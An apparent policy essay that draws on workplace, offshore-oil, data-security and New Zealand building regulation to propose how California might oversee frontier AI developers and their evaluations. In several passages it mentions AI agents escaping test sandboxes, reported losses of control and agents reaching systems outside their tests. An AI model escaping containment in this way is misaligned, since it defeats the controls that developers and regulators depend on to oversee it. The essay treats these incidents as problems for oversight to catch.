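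Safer machines and better emergency medicine probably saved lives too. Deaths at work also fell steeply in the United States after 1970, under a federal regulator that relies much more on detailed rules. The British figures are therefore good evidence that workplaces can be very safe under an open duty, but weak evidence that the duty worked better than detailed rules would have.

The record is worse for harms that develop slowly. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in Britain in 2024, about 17 times the number killed in accidents at work in 2025/26. Much of the exposure occurred before the 1980s, so these deaths are weak evidence about current practice. But HSE's *Historical picture* describes the wider trend in work-related illness as mixed, in contrast to the large reductions in injuries. Inspectors can spot an unguarded machine more easily than a hazard that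 will cause disease 30 years later.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. One shift had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing it was missing. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised official inspections as superficial. It recommended that operators be required to justify the safety of each installation in writing, and regulations introduced this requirement in 1992.

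The operator must show in a safety case that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE must accept the case before the installation can operate. As Buhl and colleagues explain, the reviewer of a safety case assumes that a system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. An AI developer that used a safety case would have to justify its safety framework as well as show that it had followed it. SB 53 does not require developers to justify their frameworks in this way or to get anyone's approval.

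Operators fill in most of the content, using engineering standards and HSE's published criteria. Independent specialists check equipment, such as emergency valves, that could prevent a disaster. HSE inspectors then visit the installation to see whether it matches the document.

No later fire or explosion on a British installation has killed nearly as many people, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. If they had happened once every 20 years on average and nothing had changed, there would still be a 22 percent chance of going 30 years without one. Oil and gas leaks are common enough to be a better measure, and reported leaks have fallen considerably since the mid-1990s.

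Safety cases were also only one of several changes after the fire. A detailed 1989 rule required emergency valves on pipelines, operators had just seen what a disaster would cost them, and British oil production has fallen since 1999. Buhl and colleagues say that evidence for safety cases is hard to produce because of the nature of the risk.

There is some evidence that safety cases become paperwork. When HSE inspected about 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, it found wide variation in how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment, although every installation had an accepted safety case. Stronger evidence comes from a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.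 They came to treat the work as completing documents, and they missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

### Data security and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has built a duty of reasonable data security out of a law that bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general and doesn't mention passwords or encryption. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits.

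The FTC spelled out what the duty required through complaints, settlements and guides for businesses. It did not routinely inspect companies, and usually investigated them after a breach or a tip. Companies that settled often had to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they obtained payment card details from more than 600,000 customers, and that the company had used easily guessed passwords and failed to protect its network with firewalls. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could fail the law's cost-benefit test. The court thought that possibility should have been obvious to Wyndham at least after the second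 attack. OpenAI would face a similar argument about the warnings it received before July 2026.

The FTC had less success against LabMD, a medical testing company. In 2005, a manager there installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal details of 9,300 people, according to National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down Federal Appellate Court*. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal data, as quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*.

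In June 2018, a different appeals court refused to enforce the order. The court said the order required a complete overhaul but included "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", according to Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018). Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* reports that the court assumed without deciding that careless data security is unlawful, and held that orders must be clear and precise to be enforceable.

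The two rulings are consistent. A company may have to work out for itself what reasonable security means, but a judge can't fairly punish it for disobeying an order that leaves that undefined. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) concluded that the LabMD decision would limit the FTC's power to impose broad security programmes without specific measures.

The FTC's orders became more detailed from 2019. They began to require specific measures as well as a general programme, including annual staff training, access controls, monitoring for intrusions and encryption. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, and assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions. The FTC had learned much about which measures to require from years of cases about similar failures.

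Nobody has good evidence that the FTC's data-security enforcement reduced harm. Reported breaches became more common after *Wyndham*, but companies also stored more data, criminals had more ways to profit from it, and the law required more companies to disclose breaches. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, which may have limited any effect.

The LabMD ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but it is a useful warning for Attorney General Bonta, who wants a court to change OpenAI's testing. An order to test agents "with reasonable care" would invite the objection raised in LabMD, that the order was too vague to enforce. The court could avoid that objection by ordering OpenAI to check every network connection before a cyber evaluation and to have someone on duty who can stop the evaluation.

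### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code, which took effect in January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was to encourage innovation and efficiency. The code set objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety. These were closer to open-ended targets than to a duty of care, but like a duty of care, they let builders choose their methods.

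A new Building Industry Authority was supposed to publish "acceptable solutions", which builders could follow to be sure of complying. These covered very little of what people were starting to build. The one for exterior walls nominally covered three types of cladding and gave windows no effective coverage, according to the trade magazine Building Today. Architects and builders had to use their own judgement for the rest.

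Checks on building work were weaker still. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, notes that the law didn't require inspections during construction. Either a local council or a private certifier could approve the work, and councils had to accept private certificates. Neither councils nor certifiers could reliably judge the new cladding systems, and many certifiers were poorly trained. Some councils avoided strict enforcement because they wanted development. Developers could choose both where to build and who approved the work, which led to what May describes as a race to the bottom.

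Walls in New Zealand homes began to leak and rot in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002. PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, assuming about 42,000 affected homes (Zuccollo and Hensen 2012, *Weathertight buildings*). Other estimates reached $23 billion for 89,000 homes and $33 billion for 110,000. All three imply between $260,000 and $300,000 per home, so they differ mainly in how many homes they assume leaked.

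The performance-based code was probably not the main cause of New Zealand's leaks. Similar claddings also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more detailed codes. Untreated timber made New Zealand's walls rot faster. But Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until officials updated the code, and American homeowners sued the manufacturers. May concludes that the problem would probably have arisen in New Zealand under the old rules too, but that someone would have dealt with it before it became a crisis.

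Building Today defends the code by arguing that no leaky building complied with it. This defence is weaker than it appears, because a rule to keep water out doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a wall meets it until the frame has rotted. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk had the same weakness.

Many who had saved money on construction never paid for the repairs. Several large builders went into receivership, insurers stopped covering private certifiers, and homeowners sued their councils. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* criticises the weak feedback from local authorities, whose experience should have helped the central regulator improve the system.

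The government kept the performance-based approach but made it more cautious in 2004, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003) reported that ministers expected their reforms to add about 3 percent to the cost of a new house. That is $9,000 on a $300,000 house, so the reforms would pay for themselves if they prevented a $270,000 repair on one house in 30.

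### When it makes sense to let companies plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when a government should require companies to plan for safety instead of giving them detailed rules or performance targets. Officials can set a target if they can measure harm cheaply, and they can prescribe a method if companies are alike and their technology is stable. Planning requirements are most useful when harm is expensive to measure and companies differ or their technology is changing.

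Frontier AI fits this description because its technology changes quickly and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe well enough to set a target for it. If the technology stabilized, detailed rules would be more attractive because there are few developers and they are similar.

Coglianese and Lazer also model a company's incentives. Without a law, the company will study a risk if it expects its own net gain from acting on the findings to exceed the cost of the study, and it will act afterwards if that gain is positive. Sometimes, then, requiring the study is enough to get the company to act. Massachusetts requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities had still carried out at least some of the projects, probably because using fewer chemicals can save money.

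A developer may not save any money by preventing a critical harm. Suppose a developer called Fernhill could study its containment for $200,000, with a one-in-four chance of finding that it needs a $2 million review. If Fernhill expects no benefit from the review and can ignore the result, the study costs it $200,000. If the state will force it to act on the result, the expected cost rises to $700,000, and Fernhill has more reason not to do the study. The law therefore has to require both the study and action on its findings, and officials must be able to tell whether the study was any good.

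American food regulators had trouble checking the quality of plants' safety plans. Since the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants have had to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. Every plant had government inspectors on site, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. When specialists reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44. At 42 of these, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review every plan.

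Even so, *Salmonella* contamination fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven food-borne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Plans with serious gaps may still have led plants to clean up. But regulators also tested the meat for *Salmonella* against fixed limits, so these declines can't be attributed to the planning requirement alone.

If California puts verifiers on site at frontier developers, they will need the skill that the resident meat inspectors lacked.

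### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Four conditions help explain why some of these regimes did better than others.

| Condition | British workplaces | Offshore oil | Data security | New Zealand homes, 1993–2004 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled inspectors | Yes | Yes | Mostly after a breach | No | Very few |
| Frequent small failures to learn from | Accidents | Leaks | Breaches | Yes, but hidden for years | Yes for containment, no for mass-casualty misuse |
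| Content that hardens into codes | Approved codes and regulations | Engineering standards and some detailed rules | More detailed orders | Too little, too late | Only just begun |
| Someone who pays | Employers and insurers | Operators | Often customers and banks | Mainly homeowners and councils | Developers for smaller losses, the public for catastrophes |

The shortage of inspectors would be the easiest problem to fix. Inspectors spend about 5,000 hours a year on routine checks at a typical American nuclear plant with two reactors, according to May, which is roughly the work of three full-time people. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI. Giving each of ten frontier developers as much attention as the nuclear plant would take about 30 inspectors, who would cost only $30 million a year even at $1 million each. It would be harder to find 30 people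 who can judge an evaluation and don't hope to work for the company they are inspecting.

OSHA, the American workplace regulator, has more than 25,000 facilities under its chemical safety rule, far too many to approve every plan in advance. A frontier AI regulator would oversee so few companies that it could read every safety case before a release. But it would deal with the same companies year after year. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, warns that regulation of systems and results can lead to subtle forms of capture. An inspector who spends years with one developer may come to share its assumptions. Rotating inspectors between companies would reduce this risk and let them compare methods.

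Small containment failures happen often enough for regulators to learn from them. From OpenAI's reported 80 losses of control, regulators could learn which barriers fail and how long staff take to notice, much as they can from offshore leaks. They would learn almost nothing about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Even within one industry, small accidents can be poor predictors of large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its improving personal injury record as a sign that the plant was safe from major accidents.

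AI codes will also have to be settled much faster than British ones were. New Zealand shows the risk when official solutions cover the previous decade's materials but builders use new ones. A regulator can't write a code for every new type of agent before its release, but it can suspend a practice that keeps failing until the code is updated, as Vancouver did. For example, if an agent escapes a particular sandbox, the regulator could stop cyber evaluations that use that sandbox and let other tests continue.

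No developer could fully compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack, and insurance doesn't cover the rest if insurers discover the risk only after the losses, as they did with New Zealand's building certifiers. Frontier developers could at least pay for inspection in advance, as offshore operators do when HSE charges them to assess their safety cases.

Because critical harms are rare, offshore oil is a closer model for frontier AI than ordinary workplaces are. An AI regulator could publish the number of times agents reach systems outside their tests, rather than the number of catastrophes, using the same definition each year. It would also need to report how many tests developers ran, since the number could fall just because companies had stopped testing.
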